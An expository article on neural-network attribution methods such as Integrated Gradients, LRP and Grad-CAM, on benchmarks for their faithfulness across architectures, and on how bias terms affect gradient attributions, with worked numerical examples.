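# How architecture and training affect the attribution of neural network decisions

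## What attribution is and what makes it faithful

Attribution means scoring each part of a neural network's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. The parts may be the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and researchers also score neurons and other components inside the network. A doctor might use the scores to see which region of a scan led to a network's diagnosis. An engineer might use them to find out that a network recognizes boats by the surrounding water.

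Dozens of methods compute such scores, and they often disagree. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement arises because the methods define "contribution" differently. The network matters too, because a formula that is accurate on one network can give misleading scores on another with a different architecture or training.

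### Networks, logits and gradients

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and passes every result through a simple curve, the activation function. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, write this, apart from an optional pooling step that merges neighbouring values, as

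F₀(x) = x, and Fₗ(x) = φₗ(Wₗ Fₗ₋₁(x) + bₗ) for each later layer l,

where W holds the weights, b the biases and φ is the activation function. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Convolutional layers, the standard building block of image networks, fit the same formula, since they are matrix multiplications that reuse one small set of weights at every position.

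The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which another function turns into a probability. Attribution methods usually explain the logit of a single class, written F(x) below. The gradient of F is the list of slopes ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes as input i increases slightly and all other inputs stay fixed. So many methods start from the gradient because one backward pass through the network computes every slope.

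### The case where attribution is exact

There is little dispute about how to attribute the output of a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a formula that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where the slopes are 1.05 and 10. If the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the final capital is 115,000 dollars. The first investment supplies 105,000 of this and the second 10,000, so the first contributes more even though its slope is smaller. An investor would use the slopes to decide where to put the next dollar, but would multiply each slope by the amount invested to find out where the capital came from.

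Those products are the method known as Input×Gradient:

score of input i = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

In a linear model F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the slope for input i is wᵢ everywhere, so its score is wᵢxᵢ, and the scores sum to the output. Setting one or more inputs to zero lowers the output by exactly the sum of their scores, whatever values the other inputs have, so the scores fully explain the model's behaviour.

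That result holds when contributions are measured from zero and the model has no intercept, a constant added to the output that belongs to no input. The baseline, x′, is the reference point from which contributions are measured. Completeness is the property that the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline.

### The main families of method

The simplest way to attribute a deep network's decision is to use the gradient directly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the saliency map, which shows the magnitude of the gradient at each pixel and takes one backward pass to compute. The method's best-known fault is saturation, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates with the one-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1,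 then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input receives no attribution, even though moving it from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Input×Gradient fails in the same way, because 2 × 0 is 0.

Integrated Gradients (IG), the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

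IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½, and ½ × 2 gives the correct score of 1. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path recovers the total change between its ends. In practice, the method needs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, while the plain gradient needs one.

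IG attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), IG gives each input ½. With (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1. Both answers are correct relative to their baselines. (Input×Gradient gives each input 1 here, a total of 2 for an output of 1, so it violates completeness.) For images the usual baseline is black, and where black is stored as zero, a black pixel always receives zero attribution, however much the network relies on it.

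Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, works backwards from the output. The procedure treats the output score as a stock of "relevance" and passes it down one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. If neuron k holds relevance Rₖ, then a neuron i that feeds it, with activation aᵢ and connecting weight wᵢₖ, receives

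Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

which is a share in proportion to what neuron i supplied on the way forward. Neuron i then adds up its shares from all the neurons it feeds. When the denominator comes close to zero the shares blow up, so the common variant ε-LRP adds a small constant there. Ancona and colleagues proved that with ReLU as the only activation function, and with that constant small enough to neglect, ε-LRP gives the same scores as Input×Gradient. Two methods with quite different stories behind them turn out to be one calculation.

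Bach and colleagues also warned that a method can satisfy completeness and still attribute a prediction wrongly. They constructed a rule that keeps the total constant but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input can ever count against the class. Such an explanation is unrealistic for most problems.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks, does not go back to the pixels at all. It stops at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each marking where some pattern occurs. The calculation has two steps. The first averages the slope of the logit over all Z positions of feature map Aᵏ to get one weight for the map, αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂F/∂Aᵏ. The second adds the maps together with those weights and drops negative values:

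heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

For the image classifiers VGG and AlexNet, the result is a 14 × 14 grid, which software stretches to cover the image. The grid separates the cat from the dog in a photograph of both, but it cannot show which details of the cat mattered. Its values also do not sum to the change in the logit.

Perturbation methods skip the calculus and change the input. Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, covers one region, reruns the network and records the drop:

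score of region i = F(x) − F(x with region i replaced by the baseline)

RISE averages the outputs over many random masks. LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs on masked copies and uses its coefficients as attributions, and Shapley values average the effect of adding a feature over every possible subset of the others. These methods need only the network's inputs and outputs and measure an effect directly, but they are slow, and their results depend on the size of the covering patch. A masked image may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the logit may fall because the input is strange rather than because information is missing.

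Even a direct measurement does not settle which method is best. On a network that reads handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels one at a time in the order each method ranked them. Deleting the pixels occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 deletions the IG ranking had the larger effect. Their explanation is that occlusion tests each pixel alone, while IG better captures pixels that matter jointly, such as a patch of background whose emptiness helps identify a zero.

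### From inputs to internal components

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who study the insides of networks have largely reinvented the same techniques. For example, activation patching is the counterpart of occlusion. The researcher runs the network on a normal input and stores its activations, runs it again with a corruption such as added noise, and then repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation restored to its normal value. The component's score is the share of the original output that this recovers.

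Doing this for every component takes many runs. Attribution patching replaces them with two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between a component's normal and corrupted activations by the slope of the output in the corrupted run. This resembles Input×Gradient with the corrupted run as the baseline, and it is inaccurate for the same reason when the slope varies between the two activations. Conductance extends IG to internal neurons, and its scores for all the neurons in a layer sum to F(x) − F(x′).

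### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which evaluations often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

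People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Testing whether explanations improve users' decisions does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights showed how the model made its predictions.

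Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back and produces crisp outlines of objects. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and found that the method's maps looked much the same, so the outlines did not show what the networks had learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the same standard: an explanation that stays the same when the weights are randomized explains nothing about the model. Passing the test does not show that a map is right, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

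Tests that compare a heatmap with a box drawn around the object can confuse the evidence people expect a network to use with the evidence it does use. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf, where integrated gradients (IG) also marks some of the leaf's pixels. A box test would count those pixels as errors, but the network may well use the leaf as evidence. Such a test measures faithfulness only if something other than human expectation guarantees that the evidence lies inside the box.

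A third property is stability. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) ask that the attribution change little when a small change to the input leaves the decision the same. A strict version, which raw gradients fail in practice, requires a constant L such that the distance between two attributions is at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

How much an unstable map reveals about faithfulness is open to dispute. Jacovi and Goldberg note that inferring unfaithfulness from instability assumes that a model reasons similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. If a network's gradients jump between two nearly identical images, a faithful map of them must jump too. And a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but worthless. SmoothGrad, a popular remedy for instability, averages gradients over noisy copies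 of the input, but Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, not of the network in use.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is best treated as a matter of degree that may vary across models and tasks. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so a search for counterexamples to its faithfulness will always succeed. Measuring how much a given method loses on a given network is more useful.

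### Distance from the linear case

Ancona and colleagues introduced a way to measure that loss. Their test adds up the scores of any group of n inputs and compares the total with the change in the output when all n are set to zero. One score per input cannot describe how inputs interact, and they proved that Input×Gradient, IG, ε-LRP, occlusion and DeepLIFT pass the test for groups of every size only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case all five methods agree.

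The experiments fit the theorem. One network was a shallow classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and each word contributed almost independently of the rest. On this network, all the methods gave the same scores, which matched the measured changes almost perfectly for nearly every group size. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor even at predicting whether an input counted for or against the class. The two networks differ in task, data and depth, so the comparison cannot show that any one design choice caused the difference in results.

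For a given input, each ReLU in a network either passes its value on or outputs zero. While that pattern stays fixed, the network computes a linear function plus a constant, and the gradient gives the function's weights. Input×Gradient is therefore exact, apart from the constant, until the pattern changes. Covering a patch of an image switches some ReLUs and changes the weights, so the patch's score no longer predicts the effect of covering it. Design choices matter for attribution because they determine how far a network departs from the linear case, through the size of the constant and how quickly the weights change with the input.

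### Explaining afterwards or by design

All the methods above are post-hoc, meaning that they compute the attribution after the network has been trained for accuracy. A network can instead be designed so that its own calculation supplies the attribution, for instance by making the class score a plain sum of scores for small patches of the image. These built-in attributions need the same faithfulness tests as post-hoc ones. Supporters argue that they are faithful by construction, but Jacovi and Goldberg advise against assuming this. Many researchers regarded attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

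Some self-explaining networks have since done well on tests of faithfulness. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) evaluated 23 attribution methods on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a score that can be compared between networks. The two self-explaining designs in the study gave much more faithful attributions than standard networks. Ordinary design choices also shifted the score in consistent directions, and more accurate models tended to have less faithful attributions.

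## Measuring attribution quality across different networks

To show that one network design gives more faithful attributions than another, researchers need a score that is comparable across the two networks. Incremental deletion, the most common test of faithfulness, does not provide one. Researchers remove pixels from an image in the order an attribution method ranks them, usually starting with the highest, and record how quickly the network's output for the class falls. A steep fall suggests that the method found the pixels that mattered, but the steepness also depends on how the network reacts to images with missing pixels and how confident it was on the original image.

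### Unfamiliar images and confident networks

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how much masking pixels lowers accuracy simply because the network has not seen such images before. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs therefore remained, and the original network failed mainly because such images were new to it. Since some networks handle unfamiliar inputs better than others, a steeper fall in accuracy as pixels are masked may indicate a more fragile network rather than a better attribution.

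A network's confidence also distorts the comparison. Suppose a network choosing between two classes gives the correct one a logit 2 higher than the other, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Deleting the top-ranked patch cuts the difference to 1 and the probability to 0.73. Multiplying every logit by 3 changes neither the network's decisions nor the order in which gradient-based methods rank the patches, but the probability now falls only from 0.998 to 0.95. The drop shrinks from 0.15 to about 0.05, although the attributions are no worse. One workaround is to test only the 250 images that a network classifies most confidently, but Hesse and colleagues object that those images may not represent the rest.

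### Retraining after each deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to deal with the unfamiliar images that removing pixels creates. It computes attributions for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its test accuracy. It repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels. A faster fall in accuracy indicates a better attribution method.

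"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tests attributions with ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which deletes the inputs ranked most important, retrains the network and measures how far accuracy falls. The paper checked this method on an artificial problem with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking, with the uninformative inputs on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were deleted, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones remained. On photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients (IG) did no better under ROAR than a random choice of pixels.

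ROAR still cannot compare attribution quality across networks. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that it tests a newly trained network rather than the one whose decisions the attributions explain. It also measures accuracy, which differs between architectures for reasons unrelated to attribution.

Retraining also creates a new problem, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call class information leakage. Imagine a task in which the network must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, so the deleted pixels leave a hole on the left or on the right, and the retrained network can read the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, and the good method gets a bad score. In terms of mutual information I, which measures how much one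 variable reduces uncertainty about another, the relation is

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

where x′ is the altered image, C the class and M the mask of deleted pixels. The left side determines the accuracy that retraining can reach. ROAR is meant to measure the first term on the right, the class information in the remaining pixels. The second term is the class information in the shape of the mask. The third would offset it, but it vanishes when the mask is recoverable from the image, as it nearly always is if every deleted pixel has the same colour. Rong and colleagues trained a classifier on the masks alone, with no pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for full images.

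ROAD instead fills each deleted pixel with a noisy average of the surrounding pixels, which makes the mask hard to detect. Before this change, deleting the most relevant pixels first and deleting the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings of attribution methods (a correlation of −0.01). With ROAD's filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. ROAD also removes the need for retraining, which reduces computing time by about 99%.

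ROAD did not remove every bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78. This is probably because blurring groups the deleted pixels together, and compact holes destroy more of an image than scattered ones. When a random half of the pixels was deleted from a set of bird photographs, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy if the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% if they formed one rectangle. A network that produces smoother maps could therefore score better for the same reason. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) also found that ROAD's ranking of methods varied with the combination of network and dataset.

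### Removing parts from synthetic birds

Researchers who make their own images can cleanly remove parts of what they show. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) used 50,500 rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each defined by its combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Half of the training images had a random number of these parts missing, and every species that matched the remaining parts counted as a correct answer. The networks had therefore already seen birds with missing parts, such as a beak, before they were tested on them.

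The FunnyBirds single-deletion score removes one part at a time, records the fall in the logit, and computes the rank correlation ρ between those falls and the total attribution on each part. It then averages over the N test images and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

score = ½ + (1/2N) Σ ρ

A score of 0.5 means no correlation. IG scored 0.67 on VGG-16 (an older and simpler convolutional network), 0.65 on ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and combines information across all of them), and 0.59 on ResNet-50. All three networks classified at least 98% of the test images correctly, so differences in accuracy explain little of the variation in scores. When Hesse and colleagues retrained the networks, the IG scores changed by 0.015 to 0.031, so the gap between VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 is too small to interpret.

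The birds are cartoons with five removable parts, and Hesse and colleagues recommend pairing the test with others that use natural images.

### The in-domain single-deletion score

The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) of Hesse and colleagues applies the same principle to ImageNet photographs. It divides each image into 16 equal patches and deletes one patch at a time by setting its values to zero, which after the usual normalization is roughly the average colour. For each patch m, the test records the fall in the logit of the correct class and the sum of the attributions inside the patch, A(x)ₘ. The score is the rank correlation r between these two lists of 16 numbers, averaged over N images:

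IDSDS = (1/N) Σₙ r( A(xₙ)ₘ , F(xₙ) − F(xₙ without patch m) ), with m running from 1 to 16

A score of 1 means the attributions put the patches in exactly the right order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

A small example with four patches shows the calculation. Suppose that deleting them lowers the logit by 3, 1, 0.5 and −0.2, where the minus sign means that the logit rises. The attributions are 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. By logit drop the patches rank 1, 2, 3, 4, and by attribution they rank 1, 3, 2, 4. The rank differences d are 0, 1, 1 and 0, ignoring signs, so for n = 4 patches

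r = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

Tripling every logit would triple the drops but leave r at 0.8, so r is unaffected by a change in confidence that makes incremental deletion unreliable. However, r also ignores magnitude. The last patch counts against the class but has a positive attribution, and r does not penalize this error because the patch still ranks last.

Before the test, Hesse and colleagues fine-tune each network for 30 epochs (passes through the training data) on images, half of which have one random patch deleted. This matches the test, which compares each original image with 16 versions that each lack one patch. Because the deleted patch is chosen at random, its position carries no information about the class. They use each fine-tuned network to test every attribution method, whereas ROAR trains new networks for each method. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language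 Models* (2026) also requires training to match the test, since its definition of faithfulness says that an attribution must predict the effects of interventions used in the model's training.

The evidence suggests that fine-tuning does not change the network enough for the main objection to ROAR to apply. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images went from 76.12% to 76.92%. On images missing the patch whose removal hurt most, it rose from 41.94% to 53.97%, as expected if the network had learned to handle missing patches. The probability assigned to the correct class changed by an average of 0.049, while the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differ by 0.133.

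The order of the attribution methods also stayed largely the same when the set-up changed. The orders with 4 and 16 patches correlated at 0.93, and those with 16 and 64 patches at 0.90, though with 64 patches most scores fell between 0 and 0.06. Replacing the zero patches with random noise or a blurred image gave correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original order, and changing the random seed gave correlations of at least 0.996. These checks covered the order of methods, mostly on ResNet-50, and do not directly show that the order of networks is equally stable.

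### First results

On an ordinary ResNet-50, IG with random noise as the baseline scored highest, but reached only 0.255. Grad-CAM followed at 0.236, then IG with a zero baseline at 0.196, RISE at 0.131 and Input×Gradient at 0.07. Dropping the signs of the best method's attributions halved its score to 0.125, which contradicts earlier work that preferred absolute values. The fine-tuning also affected the ranking. Without it, Grad-CAM led the same test with 0.342, and IG with random noise scored 0.261.

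Hesse and colleagues then varied the network while keeping the attribution methods fixed. Scores fell from ResNet-18 to ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, and deeper VGGs also scored lower than shallower ones. A wider ResNet-50, with more channels per layer, scored lower for most methods. The largest differences were between families, with VGG-16 scoring well above ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 well below it. Comparing depths within one family gives better evidence about a single design choice, because VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 differ in almost everything.

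In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) reran the test and found the same order of families. On all ImageNet validation images that each network classified correctly, IG with random noise scored 0.494 on VGG-16, 0.252 on ResNet-50 and 0.137 on ViT-B/16. You's proposed method, DECAF, compares an image with a copy that lacks one patch while gradually revealing both. It raised the score to 0.64 on VGG-16 and 0.36 on ResNet-50, but reached only 0.09 on ViT-B/16.

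The DECAF scores need some caution because the method deletes the same patches as the test. In the extreme case, occlusion with those 16 patches would score exactly 1 on every network, since the logit drops it measures are the quantity to predict, and the comparison would be meaningless. IDSDS is informative for methods that do not measure the deletions directly.

### What a high score rewards

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one patch at a time treats the network as if it processed each patch independently. If a logit is a sum of separate patch contributions, as in a linear model, a map of those contributions scores 1. BagNet, a network designed to come close to this, scores 0.797.

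When patches provide redundant evidence, the test can give a sensible attribution a very low score. For example, suppose a logit equals max(a, b) + c, where a = 5 and b = 5 are evidence from two patches that each show a dog's face, and c = 0.5 is evidence from a patch of grass. Deleting either face changes nothing, because the other remains, while deleting the grass lowers the logit by 0.5. Shapley values give each face 2.5 and the grass 0.5, which is a sensible account of where the output came from, but this attribution scores −1 on the test.

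Hesse and colleagues' accuracy figures suggest that a network's reliance on single patches affects its attribution score. After fine-tuning, deleting the most damaging patch lowers accuracy by 27 percentage points for ResNet-18, 23 for ResNet-50, 21 for ResNet-152, 26 for VGG-16 and 18 for ViT-B/16. Among these five networks, the ones that depend less on any single patch also have lower attribution scores. But BagNet loses only 13 points and scores highest, so small losses alone do not make patches hard to rank. They may do so when the network also combines patches in complicated ways.

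You's figures suggest that the direction of deletion effects also influences the score. He scored the absolute size of each effect as an attribution, which would give 1 if every deletion lowered the logit. On ImageNet it gave 0.67 for VGG-16 and 0.06 for ViT-B/16, so many deletions must raise the transformer's logit. A method that correctly measured how much each patch mattered, but not in which direction, would score poorly on that network.

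The same calculation helps explain why the transformer ranks above ResNet-50 on FunnyBirds but below it on ImageNet. The table shows the FunnyBirds IG scores of Hesse and colleagues, converted to the −1 to 1 scale of IDSDS. The other columns come from You.

| Network | ImageNet: IG | ImageNet: size of effect | FunnyBirds: IG | FunnyBirds: size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
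| ResNet-50 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.98 |

On both datasets, networks score higher when removals nearly always lower the logit. Three networks are too few to establish the cause, but the reversal shows that "transformers have less faithful attributions" is too broad a conclusion. VGG-16 scores higher than ResNet-50 on both datasets.

A high score can still help someone choose a network to inspect, because a heatmap can describe a network well when its patches act separately. But the score gives no assurance about decisions that depend on combinations of patches. Ancona and colleagues' test would complement it, because that test deletes groups of inputs together.

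Other recent benchmarks are harder to compare with these results. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that a small vision transformer had the best incremental-deletion result in eight of nine classes of manufacturing defect. This seems to contradict the ImageNet ranking, but incremental deletion is the test least suited to comparing networks, and the study's results depended on whether zeros or a blur replaced the deleted pixels.

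*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. Its main measure of faithfulness, a correlation between attributions and output changes, stayed between −0.072 and 0.085 in every case and could not separate the methods. This is weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because the test altered only 224 input values at a time, under 0.5% of the image, in networks that had not been fine-tuned for such changes. The test also discarded the signs of the attributions, a step that halved the best score on ResNet-50 in the IDSDS study.

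### Localization on a grid

A second family of tests asks where the attribution falls. The butterfly on its leaf showed why boxes drawn around objects cannot settle this. The grid pointing game tries to guarantee the location of the evidence by construction. It joins images from different classes, each of which the network classifies confidently, into an n × n grid. The network processes the whole grid at once, and the attribution method explains the logit of one class at a time. The localization score for the image in cell i is

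Lᵢ = positive attribution inside cell i / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads attribution evenly scores 1/n², or 0.25 for a 2 × 2 grid. Researchers first used the game to compare attribution methods, and *How to Probe* (2025) uses it to compare networks that differ in their training. The score is a share, so it does not depend on the scale of the logits. The test also needs no deletions or fine-tuning.

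The guarantee is imperfect. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) describes a grid with two dogs of different breeds. The network classified each dog correctly when it was alone, but in the grid the features of one dog influenced the logit of the other. Attribution on the "wrong" dog may therefore be faithful, but the localization score counts it as an error. This can happen with any network that combines information across the whole image, so a network that keeps regions separate has an advantage, much as it does under IDSDS. A grid of four photographs is also an unfamiliar input for a network trained on single ones. And since the score counts only positive attribution, a map can assign large negative values to the wrong cells without lowering its score.

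Nishankar and colleagues demonstrate a different weakness in tests based on object outlines. They first recorded whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the eight networks, but the boxes were so large that a pixel chosen at random would have scored about 0.6. When they instead measured the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, those three scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.60, and no method scored above 0.60 on any network. The methods' ranking on the box test also varied considerably between networks, with an average correlation of 0.35. Differences in network size, which ranged from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, may account for some of that variation.

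## Bias terms and batch normalization

A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to the weighted sum of its inputs. It changes the output without belonging to any input, so a method that divides the output among the inputs must either distribute the bias among them or leave it unassigned. A linear model has a single intercept, which can be reported separately, but in a deep network most neurons can have a bias, and the input determines which biases affect the output.

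### Why two gradient methods disagree

The one-neuron network F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has a bias of −1. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Both slopes are 1 there, so Input×Gradient gives the scores (1, 1), which add up to 2. This total exceeds the output by 1 because the method ignores the bias.

Integrated Gradients (IG) with a zero baseline follows the line (α, α) from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The neuron stays off until 2α exceeds 1, so each slope is 0 over the first half of the line and 1 over the second. Each slope averages 0.5, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5), which add up to the correct total of 1. IG has attributed half of the bias to each input. Without the bias, the function is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and its output at (1, 1) is 2. Both slopes are then 1 along the whole line, so both methods give (1, 1).

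The bias in this example also sets the threshold at which the neuron switches on, so we cannot treat the biases of a deep network as one large intercept. The constant they add to the logit depends on which neurons are active, so it varies from image to image and carries information about the image. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites an experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. A network using only the constant, without the part that multiplies the pixels, still classified more than 30% of the test images correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing. Input×Gradient leaves this constant out of its attributions.

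### Networks without biases

In 2021, Hesse and colleagues proved that the two methods give the same attributions for a large class of deep networks once their bias terms are removed. The proof relies on nonnegative homogeneity, which means that F(αx) = αF(x) for every α ≥ 0.

Multiplying the input of a ReLU network without biases by a nonnegative number α multiplies its output by α, because each layer has this property. For a weight matrix, W(αz) = αWz. For the activation function, ReLU(αz) = αReLU(z), since multiplying by α never turns a positive value negative or the reverse. Average pooling and max pooling also have the property, as does the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero. Adding a bias removes the property, because αWz + b differs from α(Wz + b).

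The next step is to differentiate both sides of F(αx) = αF(x) with respect to xᵢ. By the chain rule, the left side gives α times the slope at αx, and the right side gives α times the slope at x. Dividing by α shows that the two slopes are equal for every α > 0. But the points αx, with α running from 0 to 1, are exactly the path that IG follows from a zero baseline. The slope is constant along the path, so its average is the slope at the end:

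IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂F(αx)/∂xᵢ dα = xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

The right-hand side is Input×Gradient, which needs only one gradient evaluation. Since F(0) = 0, the scores also add up to the whole output.

Hesse and colleagues also proved a more general version. If F(αx) = αᵏF(x) for some k ≥ 1, IG equals Input×Gradient divided by k. The product x₁x₂ has k = 2, which is why Input×Gradient gave each input 1 at the point (1, 1) and IG gave each ½.

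To find out how much the biases matter, they trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. The table shows top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-ranked) and the average relative difference between Input×Gradient and a numerical calculation of IG.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Difference between methods with biases | Difference without |
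|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences in the last column come from the numerical approximation of IG. Removing the biases lowers accuracy by between 0.19 percentage points (VGG-16) and 1.44 (ResNet-50). It had almost no effect on a small network that predicted from 118 medical attributes whether a person would be alive ten years later. Hesse and colleagues found this surprising, given earlier arguments that biases matter for accuracy, and suggested that the layers learn some kind of averaging that makes up for the missing biases. They advise anyone planning to remove biases to test the effect on their own network first.

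Homogeneity also keeps a network's predicted class the same when image contrast changes. Multiplying a normalized image by 0.3 lowers its contrast and, in a bias-free network, multiplies every logit by 0.3. The order of the classes stays the same, and the attribution map changes only in scale. When Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast, the accuracy of the bias-free AlexNet did not fall, while that of the ordinary AlexNet dropped sharply.

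The evidence that removing biases improves the attributions is weaker. One test blurred the pixels ranked least important first and measured how high the logit of the correct class stayed. On the bias-free AlexNet, Input×Gradient and IG both scored 7.38, while random maps scored 3.81. Input×Gradient therefore matched IG with one gradient evaluation instead of 128. IG scored 7.57 on the ordinary AlexNet, but comparing scores between the two networks is not very informative because the test depends on the scale of each network's logits. The test therefore doesn't show that removing biases made either method's maps more faithful.

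Homogeneity also does not make a network linear. The bias-free function ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has an output of 1 at (2, 1), and both methods give the scores (2, −1), which correctly sum to 1. Yet setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, not 2, because the ReLU's input becomes negative and its output is then zero. A network without biases is linear along each straight line out from zero, but deleting one part of an image moves the input off that line.

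### What zero stands for

The proof holds only for a zero baseline. Hesse and colleagues consider zero a reasonable choice for a bias-free network, which always outputs zero for a zero input, but acknowledge that this baseline gives low scores to features with values close to zero. This is the same weakness already described for black pixels, except that in a normalized photograph it affects pixels near the average colour.

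What counts as zero is often an accident of how someone recorded the data. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built an argument on this. Suppose that a first-layer neuron computes wᵀx + b, and that every input arrives with a constant m added to it. Changing the bias to b − wᵀm cancels the shift exactly:

wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b

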